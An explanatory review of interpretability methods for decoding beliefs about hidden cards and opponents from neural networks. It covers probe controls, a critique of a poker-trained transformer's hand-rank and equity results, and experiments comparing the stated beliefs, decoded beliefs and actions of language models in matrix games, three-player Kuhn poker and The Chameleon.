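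Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* why random networks can score so well. These networks compute many nonlinear functions of their input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a linear probe on a random network reached an R² close to 1 with only about 100 units. The network of Kamel and colleagues is based on GPT-2, which has 768 numbers in each activation.

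Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the regression in reverse, to predict the activations from the hidden variables. With 1,024 units, the variables explained about 20% of the variance in a random network's activations and 78% in a trained one's. A second trained network, with a penalty on large parameters, reached 99%. This reverse test suits poker less well because a good poker network also has to represent the board, the pot and much else, so the range would explain only part of its activations. They also suggest fitting the probe under one set of conditions and testing it under another, which carries over to poker more easily. A researcher could fit it on some boards and bet sizes and test it on others.

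Hennig and colleagues found something similar in recurrent networks. Untrained networks with suitable random parameters also allowed a linear readout of the beliefs. Trained and untrained networks differed more clearly in how their activity changed over time. The exact belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a drink, and this was true of the activity in every trained network but not in the untrained ones. In poker, this is a reason to test how the decoded belief changes after each action as well as how accurate it is on average.

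### The raw-input baseline

If a probe decodes the belief more accurately from the trained network than from an untrained one, then training made the belief easier to decode. But the trained network might only encode the cards and bets in a more convenient form, from which the probe itself computes the belief. The raw-input baseline, which is the same kind of probe trained on the game record, tests for this.

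Kuhn poker shows how strong this baseline can be. A linear regression on player 2's card and player 1's action gets the posterior badly wrong, but a softmax probe on the same two facts can match it arbitrarily closely. The probe only has to give player 2's own card a large negative score and score every other card by the log probability that player 1 would take that action with it. Perfect agreement with the posterior at this decision would therefore be no evidence that the network had done any inference.

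The network has more room to beat the baseline in Hold'em, because what a bet reveals about the hidden cards depends on the board, the pot and the earlier betting. A weighted sum of the separate facts cannot represent these interactions, so the difference between the two scores measures how well the network represents them.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares the probe with a linear predictor trained on the raw facts of the game. The predictor nearly matched the probe on one target, the opponent's mix of actions, which is nearly a count of past actions. It stayed near chance on the opponent's type and the equilibrium, which are both nonlinear functions of those facts.

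The baseline would also help interpret the Rummy result, in which a probe identified more of the opponent's hand than a card counter did. *IRumAI* gives its network 527 numbers as input, 52 of which mark the cards the opponent has picked up from the discard pile. A linear probe trained on those 527 numbers would show how much of the advantage came from pick-ups that the network could copy from its input.

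Ordinary test data may not separate the probe from the baseline well. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that classify which capabilities a question demands of a language model. On ordinary questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time, and a baseline that only counted words was right 83% of the time. On questions with deliberately misleading wording, accuracy fell to 60% for the probe and 39% for the baseline. The poker equivalent would be to test on hands where the obvious cue is misleading, such as a large bet from a player whose large bets are mostly bluffs.

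The baseline should not be too powerful, however. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting whether a model has already seen a benchmark, calls for the strongest classifier that surface features allow. But in poker, a strong enough baseline could compute the whole posterior from the record, and then no probe of the activations could beat it. A baseline probe of the same type and size as the main one avoids this problem.

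### Shuffling the labels

A probe with many parameters can fit its training data by chance. To measure this, a researcher shuffles the labels across records and refits the probe, as Shai and colleagues did with the beliefs in Mess3. Any success that remains comes from the probe's flexibility or from a testing mistake, such as fitting and evaluating the probe on the same hands.

In poker, a complete shuffle also removes the relationship between the player's own cards and the opponent's. In Kuhn poker, the best possible cross-entropy on completely shuffled cards is 1.58 bits, and the card-only posterior beats this by 0.58 bits without using the betting. If the researcher shuffles only among hands in which player 2 holds the same card, the best possible score is 1 bit, and the card-only posterior has no advantage.

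*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a restricted shuffle of this kind on language models. Its probes predict whether an activation from one point in a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early positions do so more often than those from later ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 of their main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

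*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) reports how much lower the real probe's error is than the shuffled probe's, as a proportion of the shuffled probe's error. This measure suits a continuous target such as equity. In Kuhn poker, predicting from the card alone reduces the error by 80% compared with a complete shuffle, but does not reduce it compared with a shuffle within each card.

### Control tasks and the size of the probe

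Researchers can also use random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For their control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

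| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was no better at the real task than the linear one, but it was much better at memorising. Reducing it to ten hidden units made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that limits overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

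For Hold'em, a researcher could assign a random number to each of the 1,326 possible starting hands, or to each betting sequence. A probe that can learn the numbers for hands could also memorise a table of average equities, and one that can learn the numbers for betting sequences could memorise what each sequence usually means. In either case, a high score on the real task would be little evidence of what the network itself had computed.

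Low selectivity can also arise harmlessly when activations clearly identify each word, since this makes random labels easy to learn whatever else the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts in place of a separate probe. The method scored 74% on the random labels, which made it look like the least selective in the study, although another experiment had suggested the opposite. A poker network that clearly stores the player's own cards would also make random labels easy to learn.

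A small probe can miss a belief stored in a nonlinear form, so it makes sense to report results for several probe sizes, each with its own raw-input baseline. If larger probes are more accurate on both the raw input and the activations, the extra accuracy probably comes from the probes themselves.

### Two populations of opponents

The most discriminating test uses two networks trained against opponents who play differently, so that the same record implies different beliefs. Suppose that population A plays the equilibrium with a = 1/3. Population B swaps the treatment of J and K, so that player 1 always bets J, never bets Q and bets K a third of the time. Player 2 plays the same strategy in both. When player 2 holds Q, the beliefs are as follows:

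| Player 1's action | How often, in both | P(J) in population A | P(J) in population B | Card-only P(J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Check | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The researcher trains one network on each population, starting both from the same random parameters, and then gives them the same hands with Q. The card-only prediction, the raw-input baseline and the untrained network are therefore identical for the two. Player 2's next action is also equally predictable in both populations, so a difference between the networks at this point would have to come from what they had learned about player 1's cards, which matter for predicting the showdown, and not from forecasting that action.

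The researcher should try to decode both posteriors from both networks, because a probe fitted only to the posterior for its network's own population could learn the opponents' habits from the labels. If the networks only store the record, each posterior will be equally easy to decode from either one. If they have learned how their opponents play, posterior A will be easier to decode from network A, and posterior B from network B. Both results are needed, because if one network is better for decoding both posteriors, it may simply have better representations overall.

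Kuhn poker has too few situations for the experiment itself, but a larger game with scripted players would work. The control with a hidden variable planted in ordinary text was this comparison in one direction. Hennig and colleagues' two tasks are another precedent, because an odour with no drink after it implied different beliefs in each task.

A stricter version of the test trains the probes only on positions where the correct beliefs are the same in both populations, then tests them on positions where those beliefs differ. In the example, a player 2 who holds K and sees a bet should be certain in both populations that player 1 has J. If probes trained on such cases gave J a 25% chance in network A and 75% in network B when player 2 held Q, the difference could not have come from the training labels. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the networks might store beliefs differently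 in the two kinds of position, or not compute them until the showdown.

### Checking a published result

These questions cover the most common ways for a high score to mislead:

- Which strategy did the researchers assume for the opponent when they computed the reference belief? If they assumed none, the result concerns only the cards.
- What would the card-only prediction score on the same hands, and what would the true posterior score?
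- Does the agreement persist among hands in which the player holds the same cards?
- How well does the same kind of probe do on an untrained network, and on the game record itself?
- Can the probe learn random labels, and does a smaller one reach a similar score?
- Did the researchers test on whole hands that they had left out of the fit, and on more than one trained network?
- Does the decoded belief change in the right direction when a network learns from opponents who play differently?

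## The poker-trained transformer: hand rank and equity

Kamel and colleagues tried to repeat for poker what Li and colleagues had done for Othello. In their December 2025 paper, they conclude that the quantities they decoded "correlate with theoretical belief states." The experiment shows that the activations contain a lot of information about the strength of a player's hand. It provides much less evidence of a belief about anyone else's cards, mainly because the equity used in the comparison probably ignores the betting.

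### Two million scripted hands

The training data came from more than two million hands of six-player no-limit Hold'em, with scripts playing all six seats. Each script estimated its equity by simulation and then chose an action by a simple rule, without planning ahead. Each player's style came from seven random settings, which controlled how readily it raised, how closely it followed its equity estimate, how often it bluffed, how willingly it called, how large its first bets and its raises were, and how persistently it kept betting.

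The scripts never adapt to each other. Kamel and colleagues call this a considerable limitation, but it is an advantage for a comparison with Bayesian beliefs because it makes the correct belief much easier to compute.

The games use a text format from *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (Kim, 2023), designed for both people and programs to read. Each entry gives a player and an action. For example, "p4 cbr 300000" means that the fourth player bets or raises to 300,000 chips. A record starts with the cards dealt to each player, with question marks for unknown cards. In a game between scripts, every card is known, so a complete record shows all twelve private cards before the first bet.

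For the equity experiment, Kamel and colleagues masked the other players' cards. A network trained on complete records could read those cards directly, so training would not reward inferring them from the betting. Masking the cards when fitting the probe stops the network from reading the answer, but the network is rewarded for learning what the bets reveal only if the cards are masked during training.

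### Filling in the gaps

The network has 87 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Training ran for up to 20 passes through the data and stopped early if accuracy on held-out games fell three times in a row. It took about seven hours on one GPU.

The Othello network predicted each move from the earlier ones. Kamel and colleagues instead replaced part of a record with a marker and trained the network to supply the missing part after a second marker that prompted the answer. This can change which belief is correct, because the network's input may include what happened after the gap, while a player in the middle of a hand knows only what has happened so far.

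In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1's first action is missing and player 2 then folds. The missing action must be a bet, because player 2 can fold only after a bet. The network could fill that gap from the rules, without any belief about the cards. If the gap hides a private card, the best answer is a posterior over that card, which must take into account the later betting and any showdown. A researcher therefore has to compute the theoretical belief from exactly the events in the network's input.

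Kamel and colleagues also tested how well probes could identify a hidden action. At layer 4, a linear and a nonlinear probe were both right about 80% of the time. The notation may explain much of this accuracy. An amount follows the code for a bet, and cards follow the code for a showdown, but nothing follows the codes for a fold or for a check or call. If the probed activation came from after the hidden action, the network could distinguish bets and showdowns by what follows them, without modelling the game. Folds and calls, which lack this clue, were among the actions the probes confused.

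### Hand rank

A linear probe identified hand rank correctly about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe about 98%. Some categories are far more common than others, so a probe could score well by predicting mostly the common ones. To prevent this, the researchers set a target number of examples for each category, equal to the 40th percentile of the category counts, with a minimum of 10. They also tried the 30th and 35th percentiles.

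Balancing the hand categories cannot create more examples of the rare ones. A straight flush occurs about once in 3,200 random seven-card hands, so 200,000 hands would include only about 60. The rarest categories in the study had too few examples to test properly, so the result concerns the more common ones.

The linear result is more informative than the nonlinear one, although its accuracy is lower. A linear probe given a plain list of cards would add a fixed score for each card, and no set of scores can separate every pair from every other hand. For example, K♥K♠ and Q♥Q♠ are both pairs, but swapping their spades gives K♥Q♠ and Q♥K♠, which are not. The same four cards appear before and after the swap, so the combined score is unchanged, and the two pairs cannot both score higher than both of the other hands. An accuracy of 80% therefore suggests that the activations represent combinations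 of cards as well as individual cards.

A nonlinear probe can form these combinations itself. One of its intermediate units could count the hearts and activate only when there are at least five, and another could activate when there are at least two kings. The transformer would only need to gather information about the visible cards at one position, which attention can do in a single layer.

Even the linear result does not show that the network learned to combine cards, because linear probes can also succeed on networks with random parameters. Kamel and colleagues report no results for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 80% came from training.

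### Equity

With the other players' cards masked, a nonlinear probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the player's equity. This is the main evidence for the claim about belief states, and its meaning depends on which hands the researchers assumed the opponents might hold.

The paper cites earlier work on the poker program Loki for its simulation method. *Using Selective-Sampling Simulations in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1999) explains that Loki played out the rest of a hand about 500 times before each decision. In each trial, Loki gave the opponents possible hands, simulated everyone's later actions, and recorded how much money it would win or lose by calling and by raising.

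Loki drew these hands from a weighted range for each opponent, so an opponent who had been raising received strong hands more often. The later version, Loki-2, used tables of weights to bias the choice of cards (Pena, 1999). Billings and colleagues contrast this approach with ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, which draws from a uniform or other fixed distribution.

Kamel and colleagues most likely computed their labels by ordinary simulation, which deals random cards to the other players, completes the board and counts how often the player wins. Loki's full method would have made the labels depend on the betting, but it requires a model of how each opponent plays, and they do not describe one. Loki also estimated the expected winnings from each action, including the effects of later bets and folds, whereas equity assumes that nobody folds.

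Equity of this kind depends only on the cards and the number of opponents. Betting does not change it, so even a correlation of 1 would not show that the network had updated a belief after a bet.

The correlation of 0.59 is also only moderate, although the visible cards determine equity. Even after the best linear rescaling, the probe explains only about 35% of the variance in equity (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

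Random error in the labels is probably not the main reason. Suppose the true equities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each label came from 100 simulated deals, its standard error would be at most 5 points, and a perfect probe's predictions would still have a correlation of about 0.97 with the labels. With only 10 deals per label, that correlation would fall to about 0.78.

If the labels count only the players still in the hand, a much simpler quantity, the number of opponents left, could account for a large part of the correlation. Against random hands, a player wins half the time on average with one opponent and a sixth of the time with five. On the river, a hand that beats a fraction *u* of random hands has an equity of roughly *u*ᵏ against *k* opponents. If half the positions had one opponent and half had five, the number of opponents alone would have a correlation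 of 0.52 with equity. Before the river, equities for a given number of opponents vary less, so the correlation would be higher.

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why 0.59 needs a baseline. In the Rummy experiment in *IRumAI*, the probe's 13 highest-ranked cards included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, compared with baselines of 37.3% for card counting and 24.9% for random guessing. The researcher tested the probe on whole games left out of the fit. The equivalent baseline for poker would be a probe of the same size that predicts equity from the player's cards, the board and the number of opponents, but Kamel and colleagues don't report one.

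### Why the first layer does best

The signal was strongest in the first layer and weakened with depth. Kamel and colleagues interpret this as compression, in which later layers keep only the information needed for the network's prediction.

The Othello network showed nearly the opposite pattern. The error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. With the labels *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, the accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' linear probes rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer to 99.6% near the end. This makes sense because an Othello network has to work out which discs each move flipped, which takes several layers.

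In an untrained Othello network, however, linear probes did best on the first layer, and their error rose slowly with depth, from 26.7% to 28.9%. Untrained layers have not learned to compute anything useful from the input, and they gradually degrade the information in it. The decline in the poker network could have a similar cause. The first layer may bring the cards together, which lets a nonlinear probe compute hand strength from them, and later layers may make the cards harder to recover.

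Compression could still be part of the explanation. Shai and colleagues could not decode the belief from the last layer alone in one of their networks, and they point out that a network can drop distinctions that do not affect its next prediction. But if the poker network compressed the record into a belief about its opponents, the opponents' cards should become easier to decode in deeper layers even as card-only equity becomes harder. Kamel and colleagues did not report testing this. Their experiment could have missed a belief that formed in the middle layers, because neither hand rank nor card-only equity depends on beliefs about opponents.

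### Why the probe had to be nonlinear

The paper's linearity result implies that a linear probe should be enough if the network stores the full belief state linearly. In the simplest case, hand rank, each complete state of the game gives the player exactly one rank, so the probability of a pair is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which the player has a pair. A linear probe could compute that sum and should always be right, but its accuracy was only about 80%.

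The network therefore does not seem to store the full belief state in this form. It could hardly do so, because there are far more possible deals to six players than entries in an activation. It might instead store the player's cards, the opponents' ranges and the number of opponents separately, and a linear probe could not combine these into equity.

Alternatively, the researchers may have chosen the wrong labels. Linear probes failed on Othello until Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels *black* and *white* with *mine* and *yours*. A poker network might represent a hand's strength relative to the other hands possible on the same board, rather than its category, such as pair or flush. The same pair can be strong on one board and nearly worthless on another. If a linear probe could decode relative strength well, the original probe's failure would matter less.

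Kamel and colleagues also made their claims more cautious. In a November 2025 conference abstract, they called the representations "linearly decodable" and suggested that the network approximates Bayesian updates. Their December abstract refers to "primarily nonlinear probes" and no longer mentions Bayesian updates.

### Triangles in the activation plots

Kamel and colleagues also reduced the activations to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which they vary most. The projected activations formed triangles in layers 0 to 3 and in datasets of 100,000 to 430,000 samples. Because the beliefs in Mess3 also lie in a triangle, they suggest that the corners might represent confidence in a particular hand rank and the points between them mixtures, but they leave the question to future work.

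This interpretation doesn't work for a player's current hand rank. Anyone who can see the player's cards and the board knows the rank for certain, so every point should be at a corner. A player could be uncertain about their own hand after the river, or about an opponent's hand, but the colours in the plots show hand-rank categories, not those probabilities. A belief over all nine hand ranks would also need eight dimensions, and a flat plot could show only two of them.

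A triangle can appear for much simpler reasons. Any three separate clusters form a triangle, and the clusters might reflect the type of token or the number of cards on the board. Shai and colleagues computed the correct beliefs first, then looked for the projection of the activations that best matched them. PCA doesn't use beliefs, so its triangles are evidence that the network represents beliefs only if each point's position matches a belief the researchers calculated independently.

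Two other ways of plotting the activations, t-SNE and UMAP, produced clusters of similar hands, such as pairs of particular values. These clusters are consistent with the network representing which cards a player has. Kamel and colleagues describe the t-SNE clusters as tighter in deeper layers, which is hard to reconcile with the declining probe scores. However, t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close together and can distort larger distances, so the probes are the better guide to how much information each layer contains.

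### The missing range probes and edits

An appendix proposes more ambitious experiments than those the paper reports: training linear probes for the log-odds of the opponent's range, measuring how predictions develop from layer to layer, and editing activations along the probes' directions. If the theory is right, ranges should be linearly decodable, each new action should add its log-odds update, and editing the decoded belief should change the predicted actions accordingly.

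These would be good tests, but the paper reports no decoded ranges and no edits. It decodes hand rank and equity instead, so the theory about belief updates remains untested. Without edits, there is also no evidence that the network uses the decoded equity to predict actions. The evidence from Othello was much stronger. When Nanda and colleagues edited the activations to erase a disc, for example, the average number of errors in the predicted moves fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

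### How the same games could test beliefs

The dataset is well suited to a stronger experiment because the scripts are known. For any position, a researcher can give an opponent each possible hand *c* in turn, run the script, and estimate how often it would have taken the recorded actions. The network doesn't see the opponent's style θ, so the researcher has to average over the possible settings:

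L(c) = average over θ of [σ(a₁ | c, h₁, θ) × σ(a₂ | c, h₂, θ) × …]

The researcher has to multiply the probabilities of an opponent's actions together for each possible strategy before averaging over strategies. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, always bets the strong one, and bets the weak one with a fixed but unknown probability, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After three bets, the correct probability of the weak hand is 20%. Assuming an average bluffer, who bets weak hands half the time, would give 11%. This is too low because three bets in a row with a weak hand come mostly from players who bluff a lot.

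Since the scripts choose their actions and styles independently, the researcher can calculate L separately for each of the five opponents:

P(c₁, …, c₅ | h) ∝ L₁(c₁) × … × L₅(c₅)

This holds for all combinations in which no two players have the same card. There are too many combinations to list, but random sampling can estimate one opponent's range from the five separate tables. The calculation is simplest when four players fold early and their actions reveal little about their cards.

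The scripts base their actions on simulated equity, so the researcher has to repeat that simulation for every possible hand. One set of simulations should work for all styles, because the settings affect how a player uses its equity estimate, not which cards it holds.

The researcher could then decode, for example, the probability that the last opponent has at least two pair, and compare it with the card-only and strategy-aware posteriors. The clearest comparison would be between positions that have the same cards and differ only in the betting. The card-only posterior would be the same in each, so any correct change in the decoded probability would have to come from the bets. Running the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network would show how much of that change the probe could produce by itself.

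The gap-filling task also allows a test without a probe. If the network was trained with the opponents' cards hidden, a researcher could place the gap at one opponent's cards, keep the other opponents' cards masked, and cut off the record at the current decision. The network would then output a probability for each card, which the researcher could compare directly with the posterior.

The test with two populations of opponents would also be feasible, since the original training took only seven hours. The second network could, for example, learn from players who bluff much more often.

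The scripts would also make edits easier to judge, because the researcher can calculate how much a changed belief should affect the next action. In human games, nobody knows this exactly. For example, a scripted opponent might always bet a strong hand and bet a weak one half the time. An edit that lowers the decoded probability of the weak hand from 50% to 20% should then raise the predicted chance of a bet from 75% to 90%. If the prediction stayed at 75%, the probe would have found information that the network does not use for that prediction.

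## Language models at the table: stated beliefs, decoded beliefs and actions

The poker transformer of Kamel and colleagues outputs only poker records, so researchers have to look for its beliefs in its activations and predictions. A language model can also answer a direct question about the opponent's cards, so researchers can compare its *stated belief* with the theory, as well as the belief decoded from its activations and the action it chooses. In the experiments so far, the three often disagree.

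In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026, revised in September), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu measured the stated beliefs, decoded beliefs and actions of three open-weight language models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

### Three games with hidden facts

In the simplest games, called *matrix games*, two players chose between actions A and B at the same time, and a table gave each player's payoff for every combination. They played up to 30 rounds. The hidden fact was the opponent's strategy, a fixed probability of playing A. In some versions, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the question was which type the model faced.

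The second game extended Kuhn poker to three players and a deck of 20 numbered cards. Each player started with 100 chips and received one card. Players then bet for up to three rounds, with bets of 1 to 50 chips. Language models played all three seats.

In the third game, The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word from a list of 16. The fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player in turn says one related word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is.

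The researchers tried to decode five targets from the model's activations in these games: the opponent's strategy and the equilibrium in the matrix games, an opponent's card in poker, and the secret word and the chameleon's identity. For all but the secret word, they fitted a linear probe to the activation just before the model chose its action. For the secret word, they instead compared the activation with the model's own vectors for the 16 words.

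To get the model's stated belief, the researchers asked it a question instead of requesting an action. In poker, they asked which card an opponent most likely held and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the 20 possible answers, which produced a full distribution rather than a single guess.

### Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones

The decoded belief was more accurate than the stated one for four of the five targets. The exception was the secret word, the only target without a trained probe. The pattern held when the researchers relabelled the cards and actions or rewrote the matrix games as business decisions. It also held in most cases for versions of Qwen3 without instruction tuning, so training the models to act as assistants was probably not its main cause.

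The comparison favours the probe, however, because only the probe learned from labelled games. In poker, the researchers fitted it on about 1,300 hands labelled with the actual cards. A probe can learn from those labels how these particular players bet with high and low cards, whereas a model that answers without any feedback has to rely on its general knowledge of poker.

The probe might also compute the answer itself from observations stored in the activations. For Llama, the raw-input baseline stayed at chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, which is evidence against this possibility. On the opponent's strategy, the baseline nearly matched the probe, so it provides no such evidence there.

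The opponent's type is harder because the same history can be evidence for either type. A run of As suggests the first type if the prompt gives that type the higher probability of playing A, and the second type otherwise. A weighted sum of separate facts cannot represent this dependence, so Llama's activations must have combined the history with the stated strategies.

The researchers ran this check only on the matrix games, and the raw record might do much better in poker. The same few models played all the hands, so a given action is similar evidence about the cards from one hand to the next. As in ordinary Kuhn poker, a softmax probe could add up much of that evidence from the record alone.

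In a further experiment, the accuracy of the decoded beliefs depended on how hard it was to infer the opponent's type. When the two types differed only in how often they played A, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. It fell further or stayed level when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so that the model had to work out how each type would play. That inference takes several steps, as does reading a bet in Hold'em. A nonlinear probe's accuracy declined in the same way, which makes it less likely that the linear probe did worse only because the beliefs were encoded in a more complicated way.

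### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

A model's beliefs can be accurate on average even if it updates them poorly on new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the *Bayesian coherence coefficient* (BCC) to score these updates, and applied it to the probabilities that language models assign to text. Sobotka and colleagues extended the BCC to stated and decoded beliefs.

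Take two hypotheses *z* and *z*′, such as two cards the opponent might hold. The expected update is the log-odds update that Bayes' rule prescribes, the logarithm of how many times likelier the new observation is under *z* than under *z*′. If b₀ is the model's belief before the observation and b₁ its belief afterwards, the log-odds actually change by

observed update = log [b₁(z) / b₁(z′)] − log [b₀(z) / b₀(z′)]

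The BCC is the correlation between the expected and observed updates, taken over many games and pairs of hypotheses.

Suppose a bet is three times as likely with K as with J. The expected update is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the decoded belief gives K and J equal probabilities before the bet, and 75% and 25% after it, the observed update is ln (0.75/0.25) − ln 1 = 1.10, which matches the expected update. If the belief moves only to 60% and 40%, the observed update is ln 1.5, or 0.41, about 37% of the expected update.

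The correlation does not detect this shortfall, since the BCC would still be 1 if every update were 37% of the right size. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line that best predicts the observed updates from the expected ones, which would be 0.37 here. After three bets like this one, the probability of K should be 96%, but a belief updated this slowly would have reached only 77%.

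The BCC is useful for testing whether a model learns from betting, because card counting cannot raise it. In Kuhn poker, no new cards appear during a hand, so all updates to the card-only posterior are zero. However, the BCC does not measure whether the model's initial beliefs are correct. A model that began by treating K as twice as likely as J, and then updated perfectly, would also have a BCC of 1.

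### Whose likelihoods?

To compute the expected update, a researcher needs the opponent's strategy. In the matrix games with two opponent types, the prompt gives each type's strategy. In one example, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%, so observing A should change the log-odds of the first type against the second by ln(0.28/0.63) = −0.81.

In poker, the opponent is another language model with no written strategy, so Sobotka and colleagues measured it. They gave the model the same public history with each possible card in turn and recorded how likely it was to choose each action. This avoids having to pick one equilibrium among many, because the Bayesian reference is based on the player that actually made the bet.

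The expected updates may be a flawed reference, because the researchers computed them from the models' full probabilities but set the models to choose their most likely action every time. Suppose the opposing model's probability of betting is 90% with card 18, 60% with card 12 and 20% with card 4. If it always takes its most likely action, it bets with both 18 and 12 and never with 4. A bet then rules out 4 and leaves the odds between 18 and 12 unchanged. The full probabilities instead give an update of ln 1.5 in favour of 18 over 12, and of only ln 3 in favour of 12 over 4. A probe that had learned the correct posterior for these players would look incoherent by this measure.

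### Later evidence had less effect

In the early rounds, the decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. In the matrix games, Llama's decoded updates were about the right size, with a slope near 1. But the BCC of the decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. The slope fell below 1, so later evidence changed the beliefs too little. The stated beliefs also became less coherent over time.

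Some of this decline could be harmless. Once the log-odds have reached 4, an update of 1.10 only raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.4%, so a probe trained to predict the right answer gains almost nothing by capturing that change accurately. This could explain some of the decline in the later rounds of a matrix game, when the opponent's type is often fairly clear. It is a less convincing explanation for poker, where a few bets rarely settle which of 20 cards an opponent has.

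The activations may also reflect some rounds more strongly than others. In Llama, the researchers found that the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to decode and those in the middle were the hardest. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, Bayes' rule weights every round equally, so only the total numbers of As and Bs matter. If Llama's beliefs depend mostly on the easily decoded rounds, they should drift away from the posterior as more rounds fall in the middle.

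### Steering the decoded belief

An accurate decoded belief may still have no effect on play. Sobotka and colleagues tested for an effect by steering the model. They added the probe's direction to the activations while the model ran, for instance to raise the decoded value of an opponent's card, and recorded how the model's action probabilities changed.

They compared the result with a second run in which the hidden fact really was different. In the second poker run, the opponent held a stronger card and bet accordingly. If steering the belief works like a real change in the evidence, it should bring the model's action probabilities closer to those in the second run. By chance, it would do so half the time.

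In the matrix games, steering moved the probabilities in the right direction in about 70% of trials. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the figure was close to chance (50%), so there was no sign that the decoded belief affected the model's bets. Results for the secret word in The Chameleon were also at chance, but the researchers had no trained probe direction for that test.

The effect in the matrix games is much weaker than in Othello, where editing one square removed nearly all the errors in the predicted moves. The poker test is also harder to pass, because when an opponent with a stronger card "bets accordingly", the record can change, including the size of the pot and the amount needed to call. Steering doesn't change the record, so a model that fully used the steered belief might still choose differently from the model in the comparison run.

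### What the decoded beliefs were worth

Sobotka and colleagues also asked how much the models would have won if they had acted on their decoded beliefs, a test that requires no edits to the activations. In each matrix game, the researchers used the decoded probability that the opponent would play A to find the action with the higher expected payoff, then compared that payoff with what the model's own choices would earn.

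Acting on the decoded belief earned a higher payoff than the model's own choices in about 95% of games for all three models. This percentage counts every gain, however small, so a model that chose the better action with 99% probability would still lose to a rule that always chose it. The conclusion also held when the researchers used only each model's most likely action.

Llama's own choices closed 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. Acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, bringing the total to 97.5%.

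However, much of this improvement requires no belief about the opponent. The researchers drew all the payoffs at random from the same range, so in half of these games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In many of the others, one action is better against most strategies. Suppose that a player ignores the history and simply assumes that the opponent is equally likely to play A or B. If the opponent's strategy is also drawn uniformly at random, as in the probing experiments, the expected result can be calculated exactly:

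| How the player chooses | Share of the distance from random to best play |
|---|---|
| Llama's own choices | 34% |
| Best response to an assumed 50/50 opponent | 87% |
| Best response to Llama's decoded belief | 97–98% |
| Best response to the true strategy | 100% |

Llama therefore did far worse than a player with no information about the opponent. It could have gained 63 points by acting on its decoded belief, but about 52 of those required only comparing the payoffs correctly. The test shows that Llama had the information to play much better. It is weaker evidence that Llama specifically fails to use its beliefs, because most of the loss came from a more basic error, not picking the action with the higher payoff.

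A bias toward the letter A explains some of that loss. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%. When B was the best response, Llama gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely. The bias remained when the researchers listed B first, so it depended on the letter, not the order of the options.

The researchers then wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This reduced the letter bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but it did not consistently increase their payoffs, even though the probabilities were right.

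### Two explanations of the gap

Sobotka and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak link between decoded beliefs and actions. A model might have an accurate belief when it decides but translate it poorly into an action. Or the action might depend on a richer representation spread across the network, of which the probe's direction is only one part. The accurate information would then be present but would not fully inform the decision.

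The second explanation would make the steering results less surprising, because adding one direction would leave most of that representation unchanged. The researchers do not think it excuses the model's behavior, because every component that reads the residual stream starts with a weighted sum of its entries. The rest of the network can therefore easily access whatever a linear probe can extract.

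In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. The type could still be decoded near the output, so later layers had not erased it. We would expect this order if the belief helped determine the action, but it would also appear if the model computed the two separately and needed more layers for the action.

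Another result is evidence for separate computations in at least one setting. When the opponent's types differed only in their payoffs, the type was hardest to decode, but Llama still chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. The researchers suggest that the models may have chosen directly from the history and the payoffs, without first forming a belief about the type.

For models available only through a company's interface, outsiders can study stated beliefs but not activations. Sobotka and colleagues tested three of these models. With GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the gap between stated beliefs and actions almost closed in games with two actions. In 8.5% of those games, a best response to the model's stated belief would have had a higher payoff than the model's choice. In games with three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%.

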